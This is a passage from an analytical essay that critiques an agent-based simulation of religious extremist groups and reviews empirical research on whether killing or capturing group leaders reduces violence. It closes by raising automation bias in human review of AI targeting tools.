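Each run began with 300 simulated people and 20 groups, each under a leader. The groups differed in how much they demanded of their members, on a scale from 0 to 1. People who belonged to no group were outsiders. Nobody aged, died or had children, so the population stayed at 300.

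In each of 5,000 steps, every person met one other person. Outsiders mostly met other outsiders, and only one in a hundred of their meetings was with a leader. Each meeting changed a person's scores for joining and leaving a group. When an outsider's joining score passed a threshold, he joined the group whose member had most recently impressed him. When a follower's leaving score passed another threshold, he left. A group dissolved when it had fewer than four people, and its leader and remaining followers became outsiders. When a group grew beyond 30, its most frustrated followers left together, and the most charismatic of them became the leader of a new group.

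Wildman and Sosis could also switch on two features. One added enemies, such as an occupying army, who never joined a group themselves but drove other people towards the groups. The other, sensitivity, made some people react more strongly than others to every encounter. Switching each feature on or off gave four scenarios. They tried five pairs of thresholds in each scenario and ran every combination five times, for a total of 100 runs.

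### Why a charismatic hypocrite harms his group

The program multiplied the effect of each encounter by the charisma of the person met, relative to the average for people in the same role. Whether the effect was good or bad for the group depended on consistency, written κ, which was the chance that the person's behaviour would match his beliefs on that occasion. If it matched, the encounter pushed the observer towards the group. If it didn't, the encounter pushed him away by the same amount. The average direction is therefore κ × (+1) + (1 − κ) × (−1) = 2κ − 1, and

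expected push = (2κ − 1) × relative charisma × other factors

With the other factors set to 1, the expected push from meeting a leader is:

| Leader's relative charisma | Consistent leader (κ = 0.8) | Inconsistent leader (κ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (dull) | +0.48 | −0.16 |
| 1.0 (average) | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| 1.2 (charismatic) | +0.72 | −0.24 |

In the simulation, charisma helps a consistent leader but makes an inconsistent one more damaging. Wildman and Sosis gave the starting leaders an average consistency of 0.5, the level at which a leader's expected effect on followers is zero regardless of charisma. About half of those leaders therefore drove people away from their own groups, and the most charismatic of these did the most harm.

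A leader was also less dominant than one might expect. With enemies switched on, 5 of a follower's 100 encounters were with his own leader and 25 were with fellow followers. Wildman and Sosis weighted each encounter with the leader at 5 and each encounter with a fellow follower at 2. The leader's total weight was 25 (5 × 5) and the other followers' was 50 (25 × 2), so together they had twice his influence if they were equally consistent.

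### Which groups survived

The main finding was about the total number of people in demanding groups, which stayed fairly steady within a run after an early settling period. Its average ranged from 92 to 265 of the 300 people, depending on the settings. Enemies raised the total by an average of 48.1 per cent and made it less variable. Wildman and Sosis could predict the averages closely from the two thresholds and the two switches alone, without knowing anything about the leaders. They did not vary the leaders' typical qualities from run to run, so they could not say whether worse leaders would have meant fewer members overall. When a group collapsed, its members became outsiders and could join another group.

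Wildman and Sosis based the finding about leaders on a separate comparison within each run between the groups that survived to the end and those that died out.

| Quality | Runs in which survivors scored higher | Runs in which the difference was statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's consistency | 100% | 87% |
| Group's cost | 94% | 60% |
| Leader's charisma | 65% | 8% |
| Product of all three | 100% | over 90% |

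If charisma made no difference, about 5 per cent of such tests would come out significant by chance, so 8 per cent is weak evidence. Charisma probably did help a little, because 65 runs out of 100 is more than the 50 or so expected by chance. The effect may have been so small because, under the formula, charisma helped the consistent leaders and hurt the others, and these effects largely cancelled out. The starting leaders also differed much less in charisma than in consistency, which made any effect harder to detect.

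The product of the three qualities did best, but consistency alone reached 87 per cent, so the other two added little. The consistency of ordinary followers also made a significant difference, in 73 per cent of runs. Wildman's later rule nevertheless included charisma alongside consistency as a criterion for choosing which leaders to remove. An official who chose targets mainly by charisma would pick some hypocrites who were ruining their own groups, and killing one of them might help his group survive.

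The result for cost is harder to interpret. Wildman and Sosis explain it by saying that consistent behaviour overcomes more scepticism when the behaviour is costly, but this effect is tiny in their published formula. At typical settings, raising a group's cost from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the scepticism term from 0.86 to 0.89, while a second term, which compares the group's cost with the average, falls from 1.6 to 0.4. An encounter with the more demanding group therefore has about a quarter of the effect, whether good or bad. Demanding groups may have lasted longer partly because their members were slower to change their minds.

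There is some evidence that sacrifice matters. Henrich's *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, which presents an early version of the theory that the program extended, describes a study by Sosis and Eric Bressler of 83 nineteenth-century utopian communes. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifice from their members lasted longer, but the study found no such pattern among secular ones. So even this part of Wildman's rule might not hold for a secular violent movement.

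### What happens when the leader is gone

Consistent leaders helped their groups in the simulation because the rules made them do so. But Wildman and Sosis compared groups under more and less consistent leaders, which doesn't show what happens when a leader is killed and the group is left with a successor, no leader or a martyr. A good manager may well be why a football club wins more matches, but its record under him doesn't show how it would play if he disappeared. That depends on who replaces him and how the players react.

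Testing the effect of a killing would have taken little work. A researcher can copy a run at step 2,500, delete one leader from the copy, and let both versions continue. The researcher would first have to decide who takes over, because nobody died in the 2011 program and it had no rule for succession.

The program's closest thing to a rule for replacing a dead leader was its rule for splits. If that rule also applied after a killing, the group's most charismatic follower would become leader. Suppose the group has 20 followers whose charisma varies as it did among ordinary people in the program, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Each follower has about an 11.5 per cent chance of exceeding 0.8, the average for the starting leaders. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.885²⁰, or about 91 per cent. The group would therefore usually have a charismatic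 successor, and its future would depend largely on whether he was more or less consistent than the dead leader.

A programmer could just as easily write a rule that a group dissolves when it loses its leader. Every simulated killing would then succeed, but only because the programmer had assumed it would.

### The measures that Wildman and Sosis proposed

The 2011 paper recommended several ways to weaken groups that endorse terror, besides watching promising leaders and publicising hypocrisy. Authorities could arrange good experiences with outsiders for the followers who react most strongly to encounters, in the hope that they would leave before doing anything violent. The paper advised against spending too much on these followers, because they would probably soon join another group. Long re-education campaigns would be better aimed at people who change their minds slowly, because they are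 unlikely to return once they leave. Authorities could also disrupt the online networks that hold a group together and reduce the presence of enemies.

A killing could easily have the opposite effect of that last measure. If the army fires a missile at the preacher of a sect that has had little to do with it, the sect's members may start to regard every soldier as an enemy. In the program, each meeting with an enemy made people more willing to join a group and less willing to leave. Averaged over all the settings, about 168 of the 300 simulated people belonged to groups without enemies present, and about 238 with them.

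The simulation provides better evidence for this effect than for Wildman's rule, because Wildman and Sosis controlled whether groups faced enemies but only observed which leaders' groups survived. They kept enemies either present or absent for a whole run, so they did not test what happens when an enemy suddenly appears. They also did not check how real groups respond.

Martyrdom could add to the problem. Henrich tentatively suggests that his theory about visible sacrifice could help explain why martyrdom is persuasive. A preacher who keeps preaching when he knows that a government wants him dead gives his followers strong evidence that he is sincere. The program could not represent his influence after death, because the people in it could learn only from those they met.

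### How the design shaped the advice

Wildman notes in Shults and colleagues that his simplifications of leadership and of people's motives reinforced each other. Together they were likely to make the leader look like the best target.

Dignum guessed that the simulated people chose whatever served their wellbeing, though she noted that Wildman had given few details. The published rules are simpler than she guessed. Each person's scores drifted up and down until one score crossed a threshold, and nobody in the program compared life inside a group with life outside it to pick the better one.

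She was right that the result could depend on how Wildman had programmed the leader's influence. If a meeting with the leader had the same weight as a meeting with a follower, his share of influence would fall from 25 to 10, compared with 50 for the other followers. Dignum also objects to simulating people as if they always choose the best means to a fixed goal. Real people act from altruism, imitation or even laziness, and she builds simulations in which the people settle for a good enough option. A follower who stays in a sect because leaving is a nuisance might stay even after the preacher dies.

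Two later simulations from the same circle of researchers show how much a simulation's design affects its advice. The Center for Mind and Culture, a Boston institute directed by Wildman, summarises one of them in *Charisma, Ecology and Social Collapse*. Connor Wood, a postdoctoral researcher, worked with Sosis to simulate a religious community that lived on limited resources and lost legitimacy when things went badly. The software searched for settings that would give the community the largest population at a chosen moment, and produced 16 combinations. Many of these communities collapsed soon after that moment because the objective did not reward lasting longer.

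Wood and Sosis then reran all 16 communities with a setting called "Charismatic Potential" at its maximum, and 14 survived longer. Changing one setting and rerunning the same cases is an intervention, which the 2011 study lacked. But the setting controlled how the whole community responded to a crisis, by weakening its formal authorities and strengthening supernatural belief. It did not describe a leader. The longer-lived communities also had very small cores, with a stream of converts who soon lost interest. A government worried about the number of committed extremists might prefer a group like that to a larger one that would collapse sooner.

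*A Generative Model of the Mutual Escalation of Anxiety Between Religious Groups* (Shults, Gore, Wildman and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation with no leaders. Members of two religious groups encountered natural disasters, predators, threatening strangers and strangers who seemed to carry disease. Frightened people sought out others of their own religion for shared rituals. In 20,000 runs, anxiety rose on both sides for longest when the larger group had no more than 70 per cent of the population and people often found the strangers threatening.

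Nobody could derive a rule for killing leaders from that program, because it contained no leaders. A reader looking for policy advice would more likely think of ways to make encounters between the groups less frightening. Yet Shults, Gore and colleagues list the omission of politicians who stir up religious hatred as a limitation, and in a real conflict it might be a serious one. The 2011 program could represent influential leaders but not two communities frightening each other. An official cannot learn from either set of results whether leaders or mutual fear matter more in the conflict he faces.

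### Why the highest-ranked option is usually overrated

Suppose a ministry asks a model how many lives killing each of 20 leaders would save, and that none of the killings would actually save anyone. If the model's estimates contain random errors, some will be positive by chance, and the ministry will naturally look at the highest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. It resembles the curse that affects several governments judging one killing, except that here a single government is misled by choosing among many estimates.

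If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-ranked of 20 worthless options will appear to be worth about 1.9 on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures of 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of 20 lives, as assumed earlier for governments' estimates, the highest-ranked of the 20 killings would appear to save about 37 lives.

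The same thing happens when some options are good. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate k, and the one that is really best m. Then

V(k) − μ(k) ≥ V(m) − μ(k) ≥ V(m) − μ(m)

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. If the estimates are right on average, the last difference averages zero, so the average error in the chosen option's estimate is at least zero, and it is above zero whenever there is some chance of choosing wrongly.

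The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they explain that their simulation had contained an error, which the consultant Tim Nieman had pointed out. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had printed.

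The curse is worse for options that are poorly understood, which probably include killings. Suppose a list contains ten familiar measures whose estimates have errors of 1 and ten killings whose estimates have errors of 3. If all twenty are worthless, a killing will rank first more than 90% of the time. A ministry could easily mistake this for evidence that killing works better.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is an expectation formed before seeing the estimate. Suppose that killings of this kind save no lives on average, with a standard deviation of 10 lives, and that the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 20. Bayes' rule then shrinks each estimate to 10² ÷ (10² + 20²), or one fifth, of its original size, so 37 lives becomes about 7. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that another paper proposed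 a similar method a year after Smith and Winkler's.

The method depends on having a realistic prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that an analyst whose prior is too vague will remove only part of the bias. It also describes an alternative, in which the analyst uses one set of estimates to choose an option and an independent set to judge its value. Luck that raised the chosen option's score in the first set will not raise it in the second, so the new estimate is right on average. Running the same simulation again with new random numbers isn't enough, because if the programmer was wrong about succession, both runs will contain the same mistake.

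### What validation would require

Wildman and Sosis listed the lack of testing against real populations as their study's first limitation, and they asked for more fieldwork and experiments with high-cost groups before anyone judged their recommendations. A ministry could not test the forecast for a living preacher without killing him, so it would have to use past cases.

To test the simulation against real groups, people would first need to score each past leader's charisma and consistency from records made at the time, without knowing what became of his group. Historians may remember a founder as charismatic because his movement lasted. The modellers would then fit the simulation to some groups and use it to forecast how long others survived. They should also compare its forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as expecting groups that are already old and large to last longest.

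Shults's model of religious belief passed a similar test when his team used data from one decade to forecast the next. But the team was forecasting gradual change in whole countries, where nobody had intervened on the model's advice. A model meant to guide killings would have to forecast what happened after past leaders died and how similar groups fared when their leaders lived. It should also forecast how many people die, not just how long a group lasts, because a sect that breaks up may leave behind several that are more violent.

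The ministry may not have enough cases to check the model's estimates precisely. In the earlier calculation, the consequentialist switched to killing a leader when intelligence raised the chance of success from 30 to 40 per cent. Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent chance of success for each of 50 comparable past killings. Even if that is correct, chance alone could easily move the observed rate by about 14 percentage points either way, so the ministry could not tell whether the true figure was 40 or 30 per cent. It would need about 100 such cases to bring the margin just below ten points.

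Shults, Gore and colleagues tried different social networks, distributions of danger and starting levels of anxiety, and their main results held. They still warned that nobody could use those results to explain or forecast a particular conflict. Checks within the program are useful, but they can't replace checking the model against the world, because a model can produce the same results under many settings and be wrong under all of them.

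Good forecasts could also become less accurate once governments act on them. Elkus (2013), in *Hot Models, Hard Questions*, an opinion column about security models, mentions research suggesting that financial theories changed the markets they were meant to describe. If violent groups learned that an enemy was killing consistent, charismatic leaders, they might hide those leaders or divide the leadership among several people. Past cases would then be a poor guide to new ones. Elkus adds that people without security clearances find it hard to replicate military models. A secret targeting model might therefore never get the kind of outside check that exposed the mistake in Smith and Winkler's figures.

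### Simulated people based on language models

Newer simulations could avoid some of Dignum's objections. The simulated people of 2011 had only a few scores each, but a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can play a person who talks, remembers and gives reasons. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as each participant. Its answers matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

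That result is impressive, but it concerns what individuals say in a survey. In 2025 a team that included Olivier Toubia of Columbia University compared real people with their simulated "digital twins" on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins varied less than the people did. This lower variation is particularly worrying for research on extremism, where a few unusual individuals may do most of the harm.

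Accurate individuals would not guarantee an accurate group either. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed simulations of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) and found that many researchers had judged their simulations only by whether the behaviour seemed believable. They expected language models to make validation harder, partly because it is hard to see why a simulated person acted as he did. In the 2011 program, an analyst can trace a follower's departure to a score and a threshold. A language model can generate a long explanation of why a follower left, but that explanation may not describe what produced the decision.

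Some researchers have also compared simulated interventions with real ones. AgentSociety, a 2025 paper, used a simulation with more than 10,000 language-model agents to study a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane, and reported that the results agreed with real-world findings. This is closer to what a ministry would need than a survey is. But a programme of cash payments resembles many earlier ones, and researchers can try it on volunteers first.

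Past killings would make a poor test for these simulations, because a language model has probably read what happened after famous leaders died. It could forecast those outcomes from memory and still be bad at forecasting new ones. More capable models would not solve this, and might remember more. A fair test would use only leaders who died after the model's training data ended. For any recent model, there will be far fewer such cases than the hundred or so needed to tell a 40 per cent chance of success from a 30 per cent one.

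## Whether killing leaders reduces violence

A ministry that distrusts its simulation can look instead at what happened when real groups lost their leaders. Since 1945, governments have killed or captured enough leaders for political scientists to compare hundreds of cases. Researchers use the term "decapitation" for killing or capturing a group's leader to weaken the group. A plainer name is "leadership removal".

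Studies disagree on whether killing leaders reduces violence. After a drone strike in Yemen killed the al-Qaeda commander Nasser al-Wuhayshi, the political-science site Good Authority ranked the main studies from most to least optimistic and found little consensus. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes. A group can fall apart while its former members keep killing, or even kill more.

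### Why simple comparisons mislead

Jenna Jordan's "When Heads Roll" (2009), the best-known pessimistic study, examined 298 incidents of leadership targeting from 1945 to 2004 and tested whether groups collapsed within two years. Groups that had lost leaders were, if anything, less likely to collapse than groups that had not. Among religious groups, 17 per cent collapsed after losing a leader, compared with 33 per cent of those that kept theirs.

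If groups that lose their leaders survive more often than other groups, the attacks may have strengthened them, or governments may have targeted groups that were already strong. Suppose a government kills the leaders of the ten strongest groups and leaves the ten weakest alone. If two of the strong groups and eight of the weak ones collapse, losing a leader will seem to protect a group, even if the killings had no effect on any group's survival.

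The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Sri Lankan soldiers killed Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, in May 2009, as the army overran the last strip of land his fighters held. The war ended at once, but the army could reach him only because it was winning. A study that credited his death with ending the war would largely reverse cause and effect.

### Comparing successful attempts with failed ones

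Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying only leaders whom somebody tried to remove, and comparing the attempts that succeeded with those that failed. The difference was often luck, as when Elser's bomb missed Hitler by 13 minutes. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) describes how Russian agents hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his itinerary changed and he rode with another driver. If he had kept to the plan, Chechnya would have been in the same situation but without Dudayev, and researchers want to compare cases that differ only in this way.

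Johnston collected data on 118 attempts to kill or capture top insurgent leaders in 90 guerrilla wars, of which 46 succeeded. He compared the years in which governments removed a leader with the years in which they tried and failed. The ranges below follow from his published standard errors.

| Outcome in the year of the attempt | Difference when the attempt succeeded | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
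| War ended | 27 points more likely | 12 to 43 points |
| Government won | 32 points more likely | 18 to 46 points |
| Deaths, basic comparison | 54% fewer | 82% fewer to 21% more |
| Deaths, adjusted for region and method of attack | 86% fewer | 94% to 69% fewer |
| Attacks, basic comparison | 24% more | 52% fewer to 217% more |
| Attacks, adjusted for region and method of attack | 52% fewer | 75% to 8% fewer |

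The estimated effect on victory is large, since a government in these wars had only about a 5 per cent chance of winning in any given year. But if removing a leader adds 30 points to that chance, the government would still fail to win that year about two times in three. Johnston says that leadership removal is no "silver bullet" and probably works best as part of a wider campaign.

His evidence on violence is weaker. The reduction in attacks appears only after he adjusts for region and method. Without those adjustments, the table in his paper shows a small rise, which he describes in the text as a small fall. The estimate is too uncertain to support either.

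All of this assumes that luck decided which attempts succeeded. Johnston checked that the successful and failed attempts were similar in wealth, type of government, terrain and several other respects, and only the country's population differed noticeably. But he had no measure of how well bodyguards protected each leader or how disciplined the leader's followers were. A well-run group may protect its leader better and also fight for longer. Attempts would then fail more often against groups that were already hard to beat, which would make killing leaders look more effective than it was. Luck also had little to do with the death of Prabhakaran, which Johnston counts among his 46 successes.

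A failed attempt might also do harm, for example by enraging the population, which would make success look better by comparison. Johnston therefore compared both successful and failed attempts with similar years in which nobody tried. Success raised the government's chance of victory by about 29 percentage points, while failure lowered it by about two, too little to distinguish from zero. He concludes that there is no credible evidence of a martyrdom effect. But he defines that effect as the harm done by failed attempts, in which the leader survives. If dead leaders inspired their followers, that effect is already included in his estimate for successful attempts. His results therefore show only that it did not cancel the government's advantage within the first year, and followers may take longer than that to avenge a death.

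### How long groups last

In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price (2012) used a different method, following 207 terrorist groups in 65 countries from 1970 to 2008. Of these, 131 lost a leader to death or capture. He counted a group as ended once it had gone two years without an attack. He used a statistical model from medicine that estimates how a treatment changes a patient's risk of dying. Groups that lost a leader were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not, depending on how long he assumed the effect of the loss lasted.

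The effect was strongest in young groups. If *t* is the number of years since a group's first attack, Price's formula multiplies the risk of ending by

e^(2.17 − 0.073*t*)

which comes to 8.8 at the start, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price says that there may be no effect at all by about the twentieth year, presumably because the estimate is by then too uncertain to exclude that.

Price and Jordan disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Only 40 of Price's 131 groups ended within two years of losing a leader, so on Jordan's test about 70 per cent of these removals failed. Price thinks the two-year limit is unreasonable, and compares it to rejecting chemotherapy because patients feel worse in the first few months. That is fair, but the longer the wait, the more other events could explain the result. American aircraft killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader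 of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006. By 2010 the killing looked like a success because the group was much weaker, though American reinforcements and a revolt by Sunni tribes had caused much of the decline. In 2014 its successor, Islamic State, captured Mosul.

The two studies do conflict on religious groups. Price found that losing a leader raised religious groups' risk of ending almost five times as much as it did for nationalist groups. Of the 36 religious groups in his data that lost a leader, 16 ended, compared with 3 of the 17 that did not. Because only three groups ended without losing a leader, classifying one or two groups differently would change the comparison considerably.

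Price tried to rule out the possibility that governments simply catch the leaders of failing groups by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which have little to do with how well a group is run. Groups that lost a leader this way were about 2.5 times as likely to end, but he had few such cases and the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the year it happened, removal by the state multiplied a group's risk of ending by 7.2, the ousting of a leader by his own members by 5.8, and a resignation by 4.7. The differences between these three figures were not statistically significant.

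That result bears on whether killing a leader is a last resort. Price suggests that governments unwilling to kill could shame a leader or set factions against him until the members remove him themselves. Wildman and Sosis had similarly proposed publicising hypocrisy. The figures don't prove that this would work, because members may throw out a leader when their group is already failing. Price also admits that nobody knows how long such a campaign would take. But Price's work doesn't support an official's claim that only a killing could break up a group.

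### What followers do without a leader

Killing a leader can remove a restraint on his followers, who may be more violent than he is. A leader who has been fighting for twenty years has often learned that massacring civilians reduces public support for his group, but a new recruit may not know or care. Al-Qaeda's leaders repeatedly wrote to allied groups telling them to kill fewer Muslim civilians, and its branch in Iraq ignored these instructions.

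Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau's 2017 study of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan found that militants directed more of their violence at civilians after a strike killed a leader than after a strike missed. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, credits them with pioneering this line of research but points out that they had to treat all the armed groups in the region as one. If drones became more accurate while militants became more brutal, the two trends would look like cause and effect. Rigterink found that the chance of a hit did change markedly over time.

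Rigterink gathered new data on American strikes against named leaders in Pakistan's tribal areas and recorded each man's group. For each group she compared the change in attacks after a hit with the change after a miss. Groups that had lost a leader carried out more attacks. The increase was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when it ranged from 47.7 to 70.3 per cent.

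Several details suggest that the new leaders had lost control. Attacks on civilians rose, and so did attacks that the groups did not claim, as would be expected if their leaders disapproved. Infighting increased, and there were more signs of groups splitting. A new leader also has good reason to avoid meetings and telephones, which may have got his predecessor killed, but avoiding them makes it harder to discipline members. Loss of control doesn't explain why attacks on soldiers and openly claimed attacks also increased. Some groups may have wanted to show they could still fight.

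Johnston and Rigterink could both be right, because he studied whether governments won guerrilla wars, while she counted attacks anywhere in the world by groups hiding in one border region. Other researchers have found that drone strikes reduced violence inside that region, and militants driven out of it may have attacked elsewhere.

A consequentialist would have to weigh the two effects. Suppose a group carries out ten attacks a month. If killing its leader raises that by Rigterink's percentages for three months, it causes between 14 and 21 extra attacks. If the killing also makes the group collapse a year earlier, it prevents 120. To prevent as many attacks as it causes, on average, the killing would need at least a 12 to 18 per cent chance of bringing the collapse forward by a year. The calculation assumes that the attacks are equally deadly and that nobody from the broken group starts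 another. It also leaves out people killed in the strike. One widely cited estimate, which Rigterink mentions but doubts, is that 32 per cent of those killed by drones in Pakistan from 2004 to 2010 were civilians.

### Who takes over

Even a group that stays together may end up with a worse leader. In February 1992 Israeli helicopters killed Abbas al-Musawi, the head of Hezbollah. A month later a bomb destroyed the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires and killed 29 people in an attack widely regarded as revenge. Musawi's successor was Hassan Nasrallah, a gifted speaker aged 31, who made Hezbollah far stronger over the next three decades. In Algeria, the Armed Islamic Group lost four leaders to death or capture between 1992 and 1994. All four removals count as successes in Johnston's data, yet the group's worst massacres of villagers came in 1997 under a later leader.

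Price argues that terrorist groups are unusually bad at replacing their leaders. They work in secret, so little is written down, and a leader who fears a coup doesn't want to train a rival. They also depend on belief, so they need someone to explain what the group is fighting for. He thinks a drug cartel can easily find a new boss because the job pays so well. A leaked American government report from 2010 concluded that removing cartel leaders had made no difference to the flow of drugs.

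In a 2015 study of the Mexican government's campaign against the cartels, which began in 2006, Gabriela Calderón and colleagues compared municipalities where the authorities had captured or killed a cartel leader with similar ones where they had not. Cartel-related murders rose after a leader was removed, mostly in the first six months. Homicides among the general population also rose, and stayed high for longer. When many people want a leader's post, it may be filled quickly, but the rivals can kill many people while competing for it.

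Zaryab Iqbal and Christopher Zorn studied assassinations of heads of state between 1952 and 1997 and found that the greatest instability followed in countries without settled rules for choosing a successor. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful and failed attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, a method Johnston later borrowed. When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the following year than when the autocrat survived, but most such killings brought no move toward democracy. Jones and Olken also found that assassinations generally intensified small conflicts.

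Jordan came to think that succession explains much of why groups survive. In a 2014 article she argued that the most resilient groups have local support and a bureaucracy, with departments, rules and deputies who know their jobs. Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets* introduces a discussion of her later book on why some organisations survive the loss of leaders. If she is right, an official who wants to know what a killing would do should learn more about who would replace the leader, and how, than about the leader himself.

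### Killing compared with capture

Johnston found that killing leaders worked better than capturing them. Killing a leader raised the government's chance of victory that year by about 37 percentage points, while capturing one raised it by about 7, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Price found that both killing and capture made a group more likely to end, and detected no reliable difference between them.

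Johnston's result warrants caution, partly because he classed only 25 operations as non-lethal. He counted a raid as non-lethal only if nobody used lethal force. A leader who surrenders may have led a different sort of group from one who fights to the death, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Oddly, the three successes that open his paper, in Peru, Turkey and Italy, were all captures.

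A captured leader can still provide information or tell fighters to stop. Italian police used information from captured leaders of the Red Brigades to dismantle what remained of the organisation. Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, in 1999, and he told his fighters to withdraw. They returned to war in 2004. But in February 2025, still in prison, he called on the party to disband, and in May it announced that it would. Nobody else could have given that instruction with the same authority. The evidence that killing a leader sometimes ends a war sooner is not strong, and even if it were, someone who holds the last-resort view would not consider it enough to reject a feasible arrest.

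### Whether a charismatic leader is a better target

Wildman's rule singles out charismatic and consistent leaders of demanding groups. Justifying it therefore requires proof that removing these leaders works better than removing others, not just that leadership removal works on average.

None of the studies above tested this. They didn't score leaders for consistency, the quality that had mattered most in the simulation, and Price discusses charisma at length but only as a theory of why leaders are hard to replace. In 2014, the criminologist David Hofmann and the sociologist Lorne Dawson complained that researchers on terrorism often call a leader charismatic without defining or measuring charisma. They wanted to return to the sociologist Max Weber's definition, under which charisma lies in the followers' belief that a person has extraordinary gifts. By that definition, an analyst can't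 score a leader's charisma by watching his speeches and has to know what his followers believe. Their belief may also grow stronger after the leader dies.

Some existing results offer indirect clues. A group's founder is more likely than his successors to hold this sort of authority, but Price could not show that removing a founder had a different effect from removing a later leader. In his data, losing a leader raised the risk of a group ending more for religious groups, whose leaders interpret doctrine, than for nationalist ones. In Jordan's data, however, religious groups that lost a leader collapsed less often than those that kept theirs. Rigterink found that attacks rose more when the group or the leader had relied heavily on central control, which is a sign that the leader mattered, though it is not the same as charisma. Her result suggests that the removals that most disrupt a group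 may also be followed by the most violence.

Removing a leader has weakened some groups but not others. Abimael Guzmán led the Shining Path, a Maoist group that fought the Peruvian state from 1980. His followers revered him, and he had trained no successor. Police captured him in Lima in September 1992, and the government displayed him to the press in a cage. The following year he called from prison for peace talks. The group split and never again threatened to take power, though one faction fought on under Óscar Ramírez until his capture in 1999, and a remnant survived after that. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, lost more than 90 per cent of its members after police arrested its leader.

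Mohammed Yusuf, who founded the Nigerian movement known as Boko Haram, was also a charismatic preacher. In July 2009, after his followers fought security forces in several cities, soldiers captured him and police shot him dead in custody. The movement seemed finished for about a year, then returned under his deputy, Abubakar Shekau, who was much more willing to kill ordinary Muslims. By 2014 it was killing thousands of people a year. Similarly, the Nigerian army killed Mohammadu Marwa, another preacher with a devoted following, in 1980, and his followers fought the authorities in one northern city after another until 1985.

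Guzmán and the leader of Aum Shinrikyo were captured and the two Nigerian preachers were killed, but these cases differ in too many other ways to show that capturing charismatic leaders is better than killing them. Peru and Japan had police forces that could go on to arrest other members, while the Nigerian security forces killed hundreds of people along with Yusuf, which gave survivors further reasons to fight. The case of the Sri Lankan insurgent Rohana Wijeweera is hard to classify. Johnston says that Wijeweera's movement depended on his charisma and that its uprisings of 1971 and 1987 both failed after the authorities caught him. But he could lead the second uprising only because the authorities had released him after the first, and the second failed while the security forces were killing thousands of suspected members.

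Hindsight can also bias the search for more examples. People call Guzmán indispensable partly because his group declined without him. Had the Shining Path found a capable successor, people might now cite his hold over his followers to explain why they fought on. A proper test would score leaders in advance, as any validation of the 2011 model would have to, and then compare successful and failed attempts within the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. Splitting Johnston's 118 attempts this way would leave perhaps 20 or 25 successes in each half, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

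The samples also limit what an official can infer because they consist almost entirely of groups that were already violent. Nearly every group in Price's data had carried out at least four attacks and killed somebody, and Johnston's were all fighting wars. Wildman's rule covers groups that advocate violence, including some that have not yet committed any. Nobody has a comparable set of cases showing what happens when a government kills the leader of a group that has only advocated violence. Yusuf's movement, which had fought the police only occasionally before 2009, may be the nearest example.

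### Killings since 2024

Hezbollah agreed to a ceasefire two months after Israel killed Nasrallah in September 2024. By Johnston's measure this might count in favour of leadership removal, but Israel had also killed many of the group's other commanders and invaded southern Lebanon, so nobody can say how much Nasrallah's death contributed. Hezbollah's history is also a reason not to judge early, since two months after Musawi's death in 1992, hardly anyone could have known what his successor, Nasrallah, would make of the organisation.

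In Mexico, a war between factions of the Sinaloa cartel broke out in September 2024, less than two months after American agents arrested Ismael Zambada, one of the cartel's founders. Calderón and colleagues would have predicted this pattern. But the son of Zambada's former partner allegedly betrayed him to the Americans, and that may have caused the war as much as his absence did.

The killing of Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 is too recent to judge. Even the one-year period over which Jones and Olken looked for moves toward democracy will not end until February 2027. The outcome will still be hard to interpret then. Khamenei died on the first day of an air campaign, so a comparison with leaders who survived assassination attempts cannot separate the effect of his death from the effect of the war.

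## Whether human review restrains a machine's recommendation

American commanders used software to help choose targets in the air campaign that killed Khamenei. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using several artificial-intelligence (AI) tools against Iran. He added that humans always make the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. If requiring a person's approval before anyone is killed is enough to make such tools safe, a ministry may let its software recommend killing someone.

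However, the person may have a formal veto but not use it. Whether he does depends on the conditions he works under and on how prone he is to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own evidence or judgement.

### What a reviewer needs

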